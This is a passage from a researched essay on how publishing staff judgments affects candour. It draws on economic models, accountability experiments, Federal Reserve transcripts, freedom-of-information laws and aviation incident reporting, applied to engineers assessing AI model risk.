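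A published survey answer reaches both audiences. Morris built on an informal account of self-censorship by the economist Glenn Loury, who argues in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that having multiple audiences systematically distorts what even sincere people say. Morris also briefly considers an adviser who might be biased in either direction. She can still be honest if she has only two possible messages, because neither identifies her as biased. With more messages available, advisers cluster in the middle, like an engineer who writes that danger "cannot be excluded".

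Even when the suspicion is known, experts may not shift their reports in the direction Morris predicts. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) identifies circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position to protect their reputations.

### Exposing actions and exposing consequences

In the reputation models above, the evaluator sees both the report and the outcome. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) treats the two separately. An expert makes a decision for an employer, who may see the decision, its outcome or both. Seeing the outcome helps the employer, but seeing the decision as well can hurt the employer.

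Prat assumes that the expert's signal is strong enough to change which guess is more likely to be right. A signal that is right 80 percent of the time cannot do that against a 10 percent prior, so this example instead assumes that the model is equally likely to be over or under the threshold. The engineer decides whether to hold the model back. Half of all engineers are able, which means they always recognise a model that is over the threshold but can only guess about one that is not. The other half are weak and always guess.

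If the employer learns only whether her decision was right, her best plan is to follow her sign, and she is right five times in eight. If the employer also sees the decision and expects her to follow her sign, holding back a dangerous model raises the employer's estimate of the chance that she is able from one half to two thirds, while releasing it lowers the estimate to zero. If the model is harmless, the estimate stays at one half whichever she chooses. Holding back therefore never looks worse than releasing, so she does it every time. She is then right only half the time, and the employer no longer learns whether she is able.

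These engineers become too cautious because able engineers stand out by recognising danger. If they stood out by recognising harmless models, engineers would release too much. Prat found that an employer can safely watch decisions only when neither sign is much stronger evidence of the expert's ability than the other. Watching decisions is also safer when consequences come to light more often, because an expert who fakes the clever-looking answer is more likely to be caught.

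A developer can expose its engineers' actions by publishing what they recommended, and the consequences by publishing incident records and later test results. A system card usually appears with the model, when readers can see the judgments but few of the results. Legal discovery tends to happen after the results are known, but mostly in cases where they were bad.

Prat notes that more than 30 countries have open-government codes and that all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. He quotes the US Supreme Court, which wrote in its 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". Economists have since looked for this effect in central banks' deliberations.

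But promises of secrecy are hard to keep. Once the expert has decided, the employer always gains by looking at her decision, and gains most when the promise did most to keep her honest. An AI developer has even less control over secrecy than Prat's employer, because a court can order it to disclose what it promised to keep private.

### Scoring judgments against outcomes

Being judged on accuracy is different from being paid by a scoring rule. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that suitable payments could restore honest reporting if the employer can verify what the expert reported. Weather forecasters have long used a scoring rule called the Brier score. The engineer states a probability *r* that the model is over the threshold, and once the truth is known, her penalty is (*r* − 1)² if it was and *r*² if it was not.

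If she believes the chance is 31 percent and says so, her average penalty is about 0.21. If she says 2.7 percent instead, it is about 0.29. Her average penalty is lowest when she reports her true belief. Because she can report a number rather than choose between a warning and silence, a reader can learn what she believes without taking her for an alarmist.

But the payment is only one of the things she stands to gain or lose. If the company offered her $10,000 minus $10,000 times her penalty, honesty would be worth only about $790 to her in this case. That may be enough if nobody in the office minds her answer, but not if she thinks a frank number could get her fired. The career motive also returns if managers use the scores to decide whom to promote.

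### Where the models fit AI staff poorly

Scoring and most of the reputation models require an outcome to compare with the report. Someone can check after three months whether an AI model has replaced junior researchers, but may never learn whether it could have helped cause a catastrophe, particularly if people acted on the warning. If a company adds safeguards and then has no accident, it cannot easily tell whether the warning was correct. Ottaviani and Sørensen explicitly assume that the report does not affect what the evaluator later observes.

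Suppose that only a quarter of dangerous models are shown to be dangerous, and that a warning about any of the others looks false. With *B* = 4 and *C* = 1, the engineer's cutoff rises from 20 percent to 80 percent. She now stays silent about models that she thinks have between a 20 and 80 percent chance of being dangerous, although the same punishment would have led her to report them if outcomes were visible. The employer could restore the old cutoff by punishing silence far more severely, or by paying for tests of the model without its safeguards so that more correct warnings are recognised.

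Many staff also hold shares in their company, so a warning that delays a release may cost them money even if it is right. If every warning costs the engineer 0.2 in lost share value, her cutoff in the original case, with *B* = 1 and *C* = 0.25, rises from 20 to 36 percent. She then keeps quiet about some bad signs she would otherwise have reported, even if no outsider would ever read her report. Shares could also lower her cutoff if she thinks an accident would ruin the company and a warning might prevent it.

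Conscience changes the predictions more. Morris acknowledges that advisers are more likely to stay honest if they like telling the truth for its own sake. Suppose the engineer values an honest report at 0.4, on the same scale as *B* and *C*. That is just enough to make her warn after a bad sign when *B* and *C* are both 1, and enough to keep her from warning after a good sign when *B* is 40. So a modest preference for honesty can protect against pressure to stay silent or to warn, whereas a penalty has to be set at the right size.

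Some AI staff evidently value honesty, or the freedom to speak, far more than this. Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused OpenAI's exit terms, but a colleague who valued honesty at 0.3 would have stayed silent in the same position. If only the more conscientious staff speak, each report may be candid while the number of warnings still understates how many people saw a bad sign.

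## Experiments on accountability, disclosure and anonymity

Economic models predict when exposure gives people a reason to hold back. Researchers can test those predictions in experiments by randomly choosing who expects an audience and comparing the answers. The subjects have mostly been students and journal reviewers, who had much less to lose than an engineer at an AI developer.

### Answering to an audience

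Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that you may have to justify your opinions to someone. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some participants that nobody could trace their answers. The others expected to defend their answers in a taped conversation with another participant. They told some of this group that the other person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and the rest nothing about the person's views.

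Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers were more liberal. Those with no audience averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37. People who knew nothing about their audience's views stayed close to the average but reasoned more carefully. Coders rated the complexity of their written thoughts at 2.05, compared with 1.56 for people with no audience, where 1 meant a one-sided argument and 3 meant that the writer saw merit on both sides.

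The other half marked their positions first and wrote afterward. To the researchers' surprise, their positions did not shift significantly toward their audience's. They used the writing to defend what they had already marked. Those with an audience of unknown views wrote less complex responses than those with no audience (1.39 versus 1.64), although the same audience made people more thoughtful when they wrote before taking a position.

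It is hard to say how many of those who shifted were misreporting their beliefs. The researchers had promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, yet people expecting a liberal audience listed more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones. Adjusting for those thoughts reduced the shift in stated positions but did not eliminate it. Some people may have partly persuaded themselves of their audience's view. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that people sometimes move toward an audience without noticing and sometimes do it deliberately. He called it an "elastic-band shift" when they return to their earlier view once the audience has gone. The 1989 experiment could not separate the two, because nobody asked the participants again later.

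The effect of an audience also depends on when people learn about it. In Tetlock and Kim's *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), participants read some of a person's answers to a personality test and then predicted how that person would behave. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and more appropriately confident than those who learned this afterward or never had to justify anything. A developer that wants this benefit would need to announce publication before staff start using the model. The engineer in the opening example learned of it after she had begun filling in the form.

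Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that accountability is most likely to encourage self-critical thinking when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and who wants accuracy and asks how they reached their judgment. Under other conditions, accountability can have no effect or make judgments worse. The benefits listed in a National Academies chapter include better-calibrated probability estimates, so that events people call 30 percent likely happen closer to 30 percent of the time. The harms it lists include becoming defensive, putting more money into failing projects and being distracted by details that carry little information.

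*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. At an AI developer, a safety researcher and a product manager who felt they answered to different people could therefore give different accounts of the same test, even if neither said anything false.

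### Judging the method or the result

An employer can hold people accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it proved right (outcome accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that people gave better-calibrated probability estimates when they expected to explain their method, while judging them on results did not help. In Prat's model, an employer gains from seeing results and can lose from seeing decisions. The model is consistent with the experiment because Prat's employer sees only what the expert decided, while process accountability requires the expert to explain why. An engineer who must explain her tests cannot satisfy her audience just by choosing the answer that makes her look clever.

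Later experiments suggest that process accountability is less dependable. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. People accountable for their process did better than those accountable for outcomes in simple tasks, where each cue could be weighed separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) found no benefit.

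Judging whether a model is dangerous is probably closer to the complex kind. An engineer who sees a model write excellent code and then fail a long task has to consider both observations together to judge whether it lacks an ability or only a suitable tool. Asking her to write out her reasons would give outsiders something to check, even if it did not make her judgment more accurate.

### Votes that an observer can see

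*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016 working paper, published in a journal in 2018) reports the experiment closest to a safety committee. In it, 132 students in Zurich played a game in groups of three. A coin toss selected a red or a blue jar, and two of the three students formed a committee that had to decide which jar it was. Each member had a one-in-four chance of being well informed, meaning they knew the jar's colour for certain. Members who were not well informed got a hint that was right 55 percent of the time. Members could exchange hints and chat for 90 seconds before voting, and the committee chose red only if both voted for it.

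The third student was an observer, who afterward estimated how likely each member was to be well informed. A higher estimate earned the member more money, whether or not the committee had been right. This gave the members the same motive as the experts in the reputation models. The researchers varied what the observer could see.

| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong overall |
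|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's decision | 25.8% | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| Each member's vote as well | 46.1% | 15.5% | 30.8% |
| Votes, exchanged hints and chat | 50.7% | 15.8% | 33.3% |

In the secret condition, where the observer saw only the decision, more than 90 percent of members told each other how well informed they were, and almost none of them lied. When the observer could read the chat, only half said how well informed they were, and about half of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. Members with a weak hint also became reluctant to change sides in public. When a partner who claimed to know the answer contradicted them, all of them switched in the secret condition, but fewer than half did when the observer saw everything.

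When Fehrler and Hughes published only the votes, 19 percent of well-informed members lied about what they had seen, and another 5 percent withheld it. The researchers had expected no harm, since members could still talk in private. The members who lied or withheld information may have wanted their partner to vote wrongly so that they would look better. A developer that published each reviewer's verdict but kept the discussion confidential could create the same motive.

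The errors changed direction because red needed both votes. If blue meant releasing a model and red meant holding it back, a single vote would be enough for release, and making votes and discussion visible would nearly double the missed dangers and almost halve the false alarms. If release needed both votes, visibility would instead make the committee too cautious. The overall rise in errors, from 27 to 33 percent, could be due to chance because the students formed only 14 independent groups, but the differences within each colour are much clearer.

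The students were also more honest than the theory predicted. When one member knew the jar was red, the other had a weak hint for blue, and the observer could see everything, the committee would in theory always be wrong, but it was wrong only 45 percent of the time. Some members apparently disliked lying or wanted the committee to get it right, even though honesty cost them money.

### Signed and published reviews

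Medical journals have tested how exposure affects experts giving real opinions. They ask specialists to review submitted papers, traditionally without telling the author who the reviewers are. In early 1998 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, randomly chose which reviewers to ask for permission to reveal their names to authors. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reported that 35 percent of these reviewers declined to review, compared with 23 percent of those who would stay anonymous. Among those who agreed to review, the two groups spent similar time and produced reviews of almost equal quality, scoring 3.09 for named reviewers and 3.06 for anonymous ones on a five-point scale.

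The journal then told a random selection of reviewers that their signed reports might appear on its website. Reviewers in the comparison group knew that only the author would see theirs. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) covers reviews of 471 papers. Editors' quality scores for the two groups differed by 0.04 points, and the editors would have considered a difference of 0.4 points important. Reviewers told that their reports might be posted spent an average of 182 minutes on a review, compared with 157 minutes in the other group. The extra time may have gone into careful phrasing, or into checks that did not affect the score.

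In this second trial, 55 percent of the people approached declined to take part. Reviewers learned which group their paper was in only after they had agreed, so there is no comparison that shows how many would have declined without the prospect of publication. None of those who had agreed withdrew after learning that their report might go online.

Critics of open review worry that reviewers will go easy on papers. In the first *BMJ* trial, 56 percent of named reviewers and 47 percent of anonymous ones favoured publication. In the second, 62 percent of reviewers who expected their reviews to be published favoured publication of the paper, compared with 57 percent of the others. Either difference could be due to chance, but both are in the direction the critics feared. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* reports that signed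 reviews were 5.5 percent better in a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Reviewers who signed in that trial were also more courteous and more likely to recommend publication. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of the wider literature, describes the effect of named reviewing on quality as neutral to positive.

The *BMJ* scores do not measure whether reviewers held back their sharpest doubts. The editors rated how well a review covered a paper's methods, originality and other qualities, and could not tell whether its criticisms were accurate. A reviewer who suspected fraud could therefore leave that out and still score well.

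### Who agrees to give an opinion

The clearest effect in the *BMJ*'s first trial was on who took part, and this can distort a survey even if nobody changes an answer. Suppose 30 of 100 engineers are worried that a model is dangerous. If 77 percent of both the worried and the unworried answer a confidential survey, 30 percent of the answers will express worry. Now suppose the company announces that it will publish names, and 12 more engineers refuse, as in that trial. The share of worried answers falls to 17 percent if all 12 are worried and rises to 35 percent if none are. A developer should therefore report how many people it invited as well as how many replied.

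Letters of recommendation raise the same problem. An American law of 1974 lets students read letters about themselves unless they waive that right. In 1984 the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Douglas Peters reported that letters were more favourable when the student could read them. Professors seem to have shaded their letters toward the safe answer, since they have little to gain from telling a student that he is mediocre. But outside an experiment, students decide whether to waive the right, and those who expect a lukewarm letter may be the least willing to waive it. A professor with a low opinion of a student can also decline to write. So comparing the letters that exist can understate or overstate how much exposure changed what professors wrote.

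### Anonymous questionnaires

Anonymity prevents an audience from punishing a particular person, and people admit more under it. In a 2000 study, Anthony Ong and David Weiss asked students whether they had cheated, already knowing who had. Of the cheaters promised anonymity, 74 percent admitted it, compared with 25 percent of those whose names the researchers knew and who were promised confidentiality. Employees may be similarly reluctant to admit things when they have to trust a survey's organisers to protect their identity.

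In 1995, Eleanor Singer and colleagues reviewed experiments on confidentiality promises and found that the promises modestly improved responses to sensitive questions but made little difference to other questions. Singer had also found that elaborate promises could make people less willing to take part, perhaps because a long assurance makes them suspect there is something to fear.

In three studies of college students published in 2012, Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested whether complete anonymity makes answers more accurate, using some questions whose answers they could check. Anonymity sometimes led students to report more embarrassing things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate, and they put less effort into the questionnaire. People who cannot be identified have less reason to lie, but they also have less reason to think about their answers.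 For questions that take real thought, such as whether a model could replace a junior researcher within three months, the loss of effort could matter more than the gain in frankness.

A confidential interview avoids part of this trade-off, since the interviewer can ask for reasons and the employer never learns the interviewee's name. Survey designers can also use randomized response, which uses a chance device to hide each person's true answer, but it doesn't make people think harder.

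### Applying the results to AI staff

None of these experiments involved staff at AI developers. Their situation differs from the conditions in which accountability works best, because they usually know which answer their employer would prefer. In its Opus 4.6 questionnaire, Anthropic even described the relevant abilities as ones it did not expect to see within three months. In the 1989 experiment, people who knew their audience's views and had time to think moved toward those views.

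AI staff know that regulators, journalists and worried colleagues may read what they write, and these readers want different things. Green and colleagues (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied two ways people respond to conflicting audiences. People can avoid the decision by passing it to someone else, delaying it or leaving the situation, or they can put effort into a complex compromise. A qualified sentence in a system card could result from either response.

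Many staff have also already committed themselves to a position, for instance by signing an open letter or approving the previous release. Asking them to justify their views in public may produce better arguments for what they already thought. A company could collect a quick private estimate before anyone discusses the model. In the 1989 experiment, people who marked their positions first did not shift toward their audience's views, but they also became more one-sided when they explained themselves. The company might therefore get a more independent first answer from staff who are then less willing to revise it.

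The small number of respondents weakens anonymity and makes an experiment difficult. A researcher would need about 55 employees, split at random between a group that expects publication and a group that does not, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift as large as the one toward the liberal audience. Detecting a 12-point rise in refusals, like the one at the *BMJ*, would take about 450. Anthropic has that many employees, but perhaps not that many who have worked closely with an unreleased model.

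## Natural experiments in which internal deliberations were opened

When a new law or rule exposes discussions that used to be private, researchers can study people with more to lose than students and reviewers, if a record survives from before the change. The best-documented case is the committee that sets American interest rates, whose members learned in 1993 that staff had been keeping transcripts of everything they said.

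### The transcripts in the Fed's files

The Federal Open Market Committee consists of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only twelve can vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They then erased the tapes, as members believed, but kept typed transcripts on file. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and from November members assumed that their future remarks would be published too.

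Researchers can compare what the same people said before and after they began to expect outside readers. But members never spoke in complete privacy, because the chairman, Alan Greenspan, heard them in both periods.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses data from 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 that recorded whether each member disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposal. Spoken disagreement is more revealing than voting because members often objected and then voted with the chairman. Meade (2005) found that voting members voiced disagreement over interest rates 11.8 percent of the time, while 7.5 percent of official votes were dissents. Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to voice dissent once they expected publication.

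The raw counts come from *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), which uses Meade's data and leaves out 1993. Each period has 32 meetings and about 320 stated opinions from voting members. The presidents' figures are the totals minus the governors' figures.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors' voiced dissents | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Presidents' voiced dissents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
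| Governors' dissenting votes | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Presidents' dissenting votes | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Voiced dissent fell from about 15 percent of opinions to 8 percent. If every opinion were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 80. But the same people spoke at meeting after meeting, so the evidence is weaker than those odds imply.

The votes are a reason for caution about attributing the fall in dissent to the transcripts. The Fed already published how members voted, so the transcripts gave nobody a direct reason to vote differently, yet dissenting votes fell by more than voiced dissents did. Perhaps members who had stopped objecting aloud felt awkward about objecting in a vote, or something else had made the committee more agreeable. Swank and colleagues checked whether monetary policy had become less controversial and thought it had not, since the committee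 changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. But the committee's membership also changed, as President Clinton appointed new governors.

### Newer and longer-serving members

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to remove these other influences. They studied the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light, covering the four years before and the four years after. Career concerns should be strongest among newcomers, as in Holmstrom's model, so they compared how newcomers and veterans changed. The effects of a recession or a fashion for technical language would cancel out if they were equal for both groups.

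The researchers analysed the text with a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together. It sorted the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics and estimated how much of each person's remarks belonged to each one. The researchers also separated two parts of each meeting. Members first described the state of the economy, often from notes they had spent weeks preparing. Later, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

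In the economic discussion, newcomers seemed to prepare better. A newcomer's use of numbers rose more than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, and the difference was about half the committee's earlier average. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics and sounded less like their colleagues.

Although the newcomers brought more information to the meeting, they conformed more in the policy discussion. Relative to the veterans, their statements fell by about a third of the earlier average and their questions by about half. They also covered fewer topics, and their choice of topics looked more like that of members who agreed with Greenspan.

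The evidence of conformity is firmer for participation than for dissent. The researchers inferred dissent from the topics people discussed. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct measure instead, newcomers again dissented less, but the difference from veterans was not statistically significant. The measure of preparation is also indirect, since a nervous newcomer who read out figures from the staff briefing would score well without having learned anything new.

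Hansen and colleagues calculated an influence score to judge which effect was larger, using a method similar to the one Google developed to rank web pages. A member scored highly if other members, especially influential ones, later discussed the topics that member had raised. Newcomers had more influence on their colleagues after 1993, including on Greenspan. The researchers concluded that better preparation had mattered at least as much as conformity, though they did not claim that interest-rate decisions had improved.

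Their overall conclusion in favour of transparency depends on this score, which measures what people talked about rather than whether they were right or persuasive. If a newcomer warned about unemployment and Greenspan spent the next meeting explaining why unemployment did not worry him, the newcomer's influence score would rise. It would also rise if newcomers got better at guessing what Greenspan was about to discuss.

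In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (2026), Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello addressed the quality of advice more directly. They built a model of how members form and report opinions, fitted it to deliberations from 1970 to 2008, and estimated how often members recommended the right policy. By their estimates, openness led to more correct recommendations in recessions and fewer in booms, with a gain overall. Their main explanation is that members suppressed their policy leanings to look competent and unbiased. A member who always wanted lower rates might stop saying so when the data pointed the other way, which would make that member less candid but give the committee better advice.

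These estimates depend on the model's account of what the right policy was. The two studies also differ on whether governors or presidents cared more about reputation. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cared more, and that openness made governors conform more and presidents less. Hansen and colleagues found that their results became stronger when they left out the governors, which they took as a sign that presidents were more sensitive. Both studies find that exposure changed what members said, but they leave it unclear which group's statements should be discounted.

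### Agreement before the meeting

Greenspan warned Congress in 1993 that publication would produce a "sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also predicted that members would settle their positions in private conversations beforehand. Published transcripts cannot record those conversations, so if he was right, part of the fall in dissent was disagreement moving into private.

Swank and colleagues modelled why members would want to meet first. If half of all experts are able and always read the economy correctly, while the other half guess, able experts always agree with one another. The model implies that an outsider who sees three members agree should give each a 64 percent chance of being able. If one disagrees with the other two, the chance is 17 percent for the dissenter and 50 percent for each of the others. All three look better if they agree, so they have a reason to find out privately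 what the others think and then express the same view in public.

If every member attends the private meeting, publishing the formal one tells the public no more than keeping it closed would. If some members are left out, the public can learn how their views differ from those of the inner group, but the inner group may settle its position without hearing what the others know. *Is Transparency To No Avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2013), a later version of the theory, also concludes that openness does not improve accountability, though it might improve the decision.

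Private meetings did take place at the Fed. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote in his memoir that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a committee meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Greenspan later did this at a board meeting the day before, which the regional presidents did not attend. Meyer found much more real "give-and-take" there than in the prepared statements of the formal meeting.

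This fits the counts of dissent, which fell far more among governors than among presidents. But Meyer joined the Fed three years after the transcripts came to light, so his memoir is no evidence that publication caused the private meetings. Greenspan may have lobbied governors the same way before 1993. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's unity largely to the chairman's unusual power, which would give members a reason to agree with him even without publication.

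Private meetings cannot explain everything that Hansen and colleagues found, because their results held among the presidents, who worked in other cities and were not part of the governors' talks. The committee also follows a policy close to the American law that requires federal bodies to meet in public, and that law prohibits the whole group from meeting beforehand. A less constrained organisation could hold its entire debate in informal private talks.

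### Freedom of information in Britain

Freedom of information laws let anyone request government records, so officials cannot know which documents outsiders will read, or when. Britain's act gave people this right from January 2005. Tony Blair, whose government had passed it, later called himself naive for doing so. He argued that people weighing a difficult decision become cautious if their conversations may be published.

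Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London studied how the UK's Freedom of Information Act affected central government in a 2010 book. They interviewed officials, surveyed requesters, and examined press coverage and appeals. Many officials had heard that colleagues were writing less frankly, but the researchers found little proof that the act had caused this. Some officials worried more about having no record when a decision went wrong than about having to release one.

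It's hard to know how far to trust those interviews. An official who has stopped writing things down to avoid the law has little reason to tell a researcher. But officials who find the law a nuisance have a reason to exaggerate its harm, and senior ones have the best access to the press and parliamentary committees. The lack of first-hand examples is evidence against the most dramatic claims, but not against a change in how officials keep a few sensitive files.

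Some discussion moved to private channels. In 2011 the *Financial Times* reported that Michael Gove, the education secretary, and his advisers had discussed government business through private email. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act, ruled that the act covered such messages. Gove and his advisers may have used private accounts to avoid requests or just out of political habit, and the emails alone could not show which.

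### Empty archives in Sweden and Canada

Swedes have had a right to see official documents since 1766. Swedish historians have complained of "empty archives", which contain formal decisions but little about how ministers and officials reached them. This may be partly because drafts and working notes generally stay outside the right of access unless an authority files them for its archive, so an official can keep a frank note private by not filing it.

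Canada's federal access-to-information law took effect in 1983. Successive information commissioners have warned of an oral culture in which officials brief one another by phone or in person and leave no notes. The most concrete evidence comes from British Columbia, where the province's information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported in 2015 that government staff had been "triple deleting" emails, which removed them even from the folder where deleted messages could be recovered. Her findings show that some staff destroyed records, but not how many others never wrote any.

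An archive can be thin for reasons other than an access law. Departments lost filing clerks, and email scattered correspondence that would once have gone into a single folder. In 2003 the Canadian archivists Kerry Badgley, Margaret Dixon and Paulette Dozois reported that they had searched federal records for a change caused by the access law and found no clear evidence of one. In Britain, an official review in 2004 criticised the informality of Blair's decision-making before the Iraq war, when nobody could yet request records under the new access act. The act could still have contributed to that informality, because Parliament had passed it in 2000 and it would cover records made before it took effect.

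Interviews and archives can also disagree when both are accurate. Suppose a ministry makes 1,000 decisions a year, 20 of them politically explosive, and officials stop writing frankly about half of those 20. An interviewer who asks about ordinary work will hear that almost nothing has changed, since 99 percent of files are unaffected. A historian studying the 20 explosive decisions will find half the files nearly empty. The rare files matter most for AI developers, because an assessment of a dangerous new capability is more important than a thousand routine test reports.

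### Delay, names and the duty to keep records

The Fed's five-year delay in publishing the transcripts kept them from moving financial markets. It did not remove career concerns, since most members could expect to still be working five years later, or at least to care about their reputations. A much longer delay would presumably weaken those concerns further, but then no one could use the transcripts to hold members to account while they were still in office.

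The Bank of England's rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of its meeting and reads prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, and no transcripts of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve of this arrangement because members still have a reason to prepare and can change their minds unobserved. But the public will not learn who changed their mind or why, so the first day is close to an official version of the private meeting that Swank and Visser describe.

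Whether people are named probably matters as well. The Fed's transcripts identify every speaker, which gives each one a reason to prepare and a reason to conform. British departments usually remove junior officials' names before releasing documents, so any embarrassment falls mainly on ministers and senior staff. This may be one reason the interviews in Britain found so little fear, though unnamed officials also get less credit for good work.

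The duty to keep records may be the most important factor. The Fed taped its meetings in full, so members could change what they said but could not speak off the record without leaving the room. In most government offices, staff decide whether to write something down, and laws against destroying records do not help if nobody creates them. British Columbia passed legislation on documenting important decisions in 2017, but a note that reads "ministers discussed the options" might satisfy such a rule and still be useless to a historian.

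None of these comparisons isolates the effect of one feature. The Fed differs from a British ministry in how long it waits to publish, whether it names speakers and whether it tapes meetings, but also in having a few economists discuss the same subject eight times a year. A researcher could learn more if an institution changed only one rule, for example by publishing the same kind of minutes with names in some years and without them in others.

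### Liability, share prices and short-lived records

An engineer at an AI developer has more to fear from publication than a central banker, because her warning can be used in a product-liability suit against her employer or lower the value of her shares. Governments are also sued, but their employees don't own shares in them. Her manager can also dismiss her more easily than Greenspan could have removed a regional president, who answered to a separate board. For these reasons, conformity should be stronger at an AI developer than it was at the Fed.

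AI staff could also prepare more carefully, especially since many are new to their companies and have reputations to make. But the Fed's newcomers gained personally from sounding well informed because the transcripts carried their names. An engineer whose careful analysis appears in an unsigned paragraph of a system card gets little of that benefit, and her manager may still know that an awkward finding was hers.

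Delay is also less useful to AI developers. Under a five-year rule, readers in late 2026 would be learning what staff thought of the models of 2021, before ChatGPT. That would help historians more than regulators. With a shorter delay, say six months after a model's release, outsiders would see the staff's judgments while people were still using the model, but those judgments could still affect the share price. A court order could cut either delay short.

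The largest difference between public bodies and AI developers is in which records would survive. Public-records laws restrict what officials may destroy, even if they do not always require officials to write things down. Private companies have more freedom to delete messages, and Google deleted chats even when it had a duty to keep them. If an AI developer announced that it would publish its safety discussions, staff could move their frank comments to a channel that keeps no records. Researchers who later compared the records might find fewer disagreements, as Meade and Stasavage did, but without a complete recording of the meetings they could not tell whether staff had stopped disagreeing or had only stopped doing it in writing.

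## Protected incident reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation regulators and health legislators have tried to get franker reports by limiting who sees them and how they can be used. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish them. Hospitals rely more on legal privilege, which keeps their reviews of medical errors out of court.

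### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early in cloud and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake, narrowly missed the mountain, and realized it only after landing. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots told their company's new internal reporting program, and United warned all its pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

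In May 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a national reporting program. It promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence, according to the agency's chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). According to General Aviation News (2012), nobody submitted a report, because the FAA could take away a pilot's licence. The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

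The FAA offered immunity under both programs, so the change of recipient probably explains much of the difference. However, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes another change. The FAA negotiated with the main pilots' and controllers' organisations and agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database, and the organisations agreed to urge their members to take part. Eisenbraun puts the rise in reports at about tenfold, so the FAA's own program must have received some, but both accounts agree that it received very few.

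### What happens to a report

A pilot who misreads a clearance and descends to the wrong altitude, without anyone being hurt, has ten days to send NASA a form if she wants protection from a penalty. A lawyer who knows aviation reads the form first. NASA sends it, with her name on it, to the Justice Department if it describes a crime, or to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, if it describes an accident. NASA tells her if it forwards the form.

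Otherwise the form goes to an analyst with experience of flying or air traffic control, who may phone the reporter for details. In 1979 analysts wanted to call back about 16 percent of reporters and reached about 70 percent of those. The analyst then removes the strip with the reporter's name on it, deletes anything else that could identify her or her airline, and adds the account to a database. NASA stamps the strip with the date and posts it back to her as a receipt, along with a safety newsletter.

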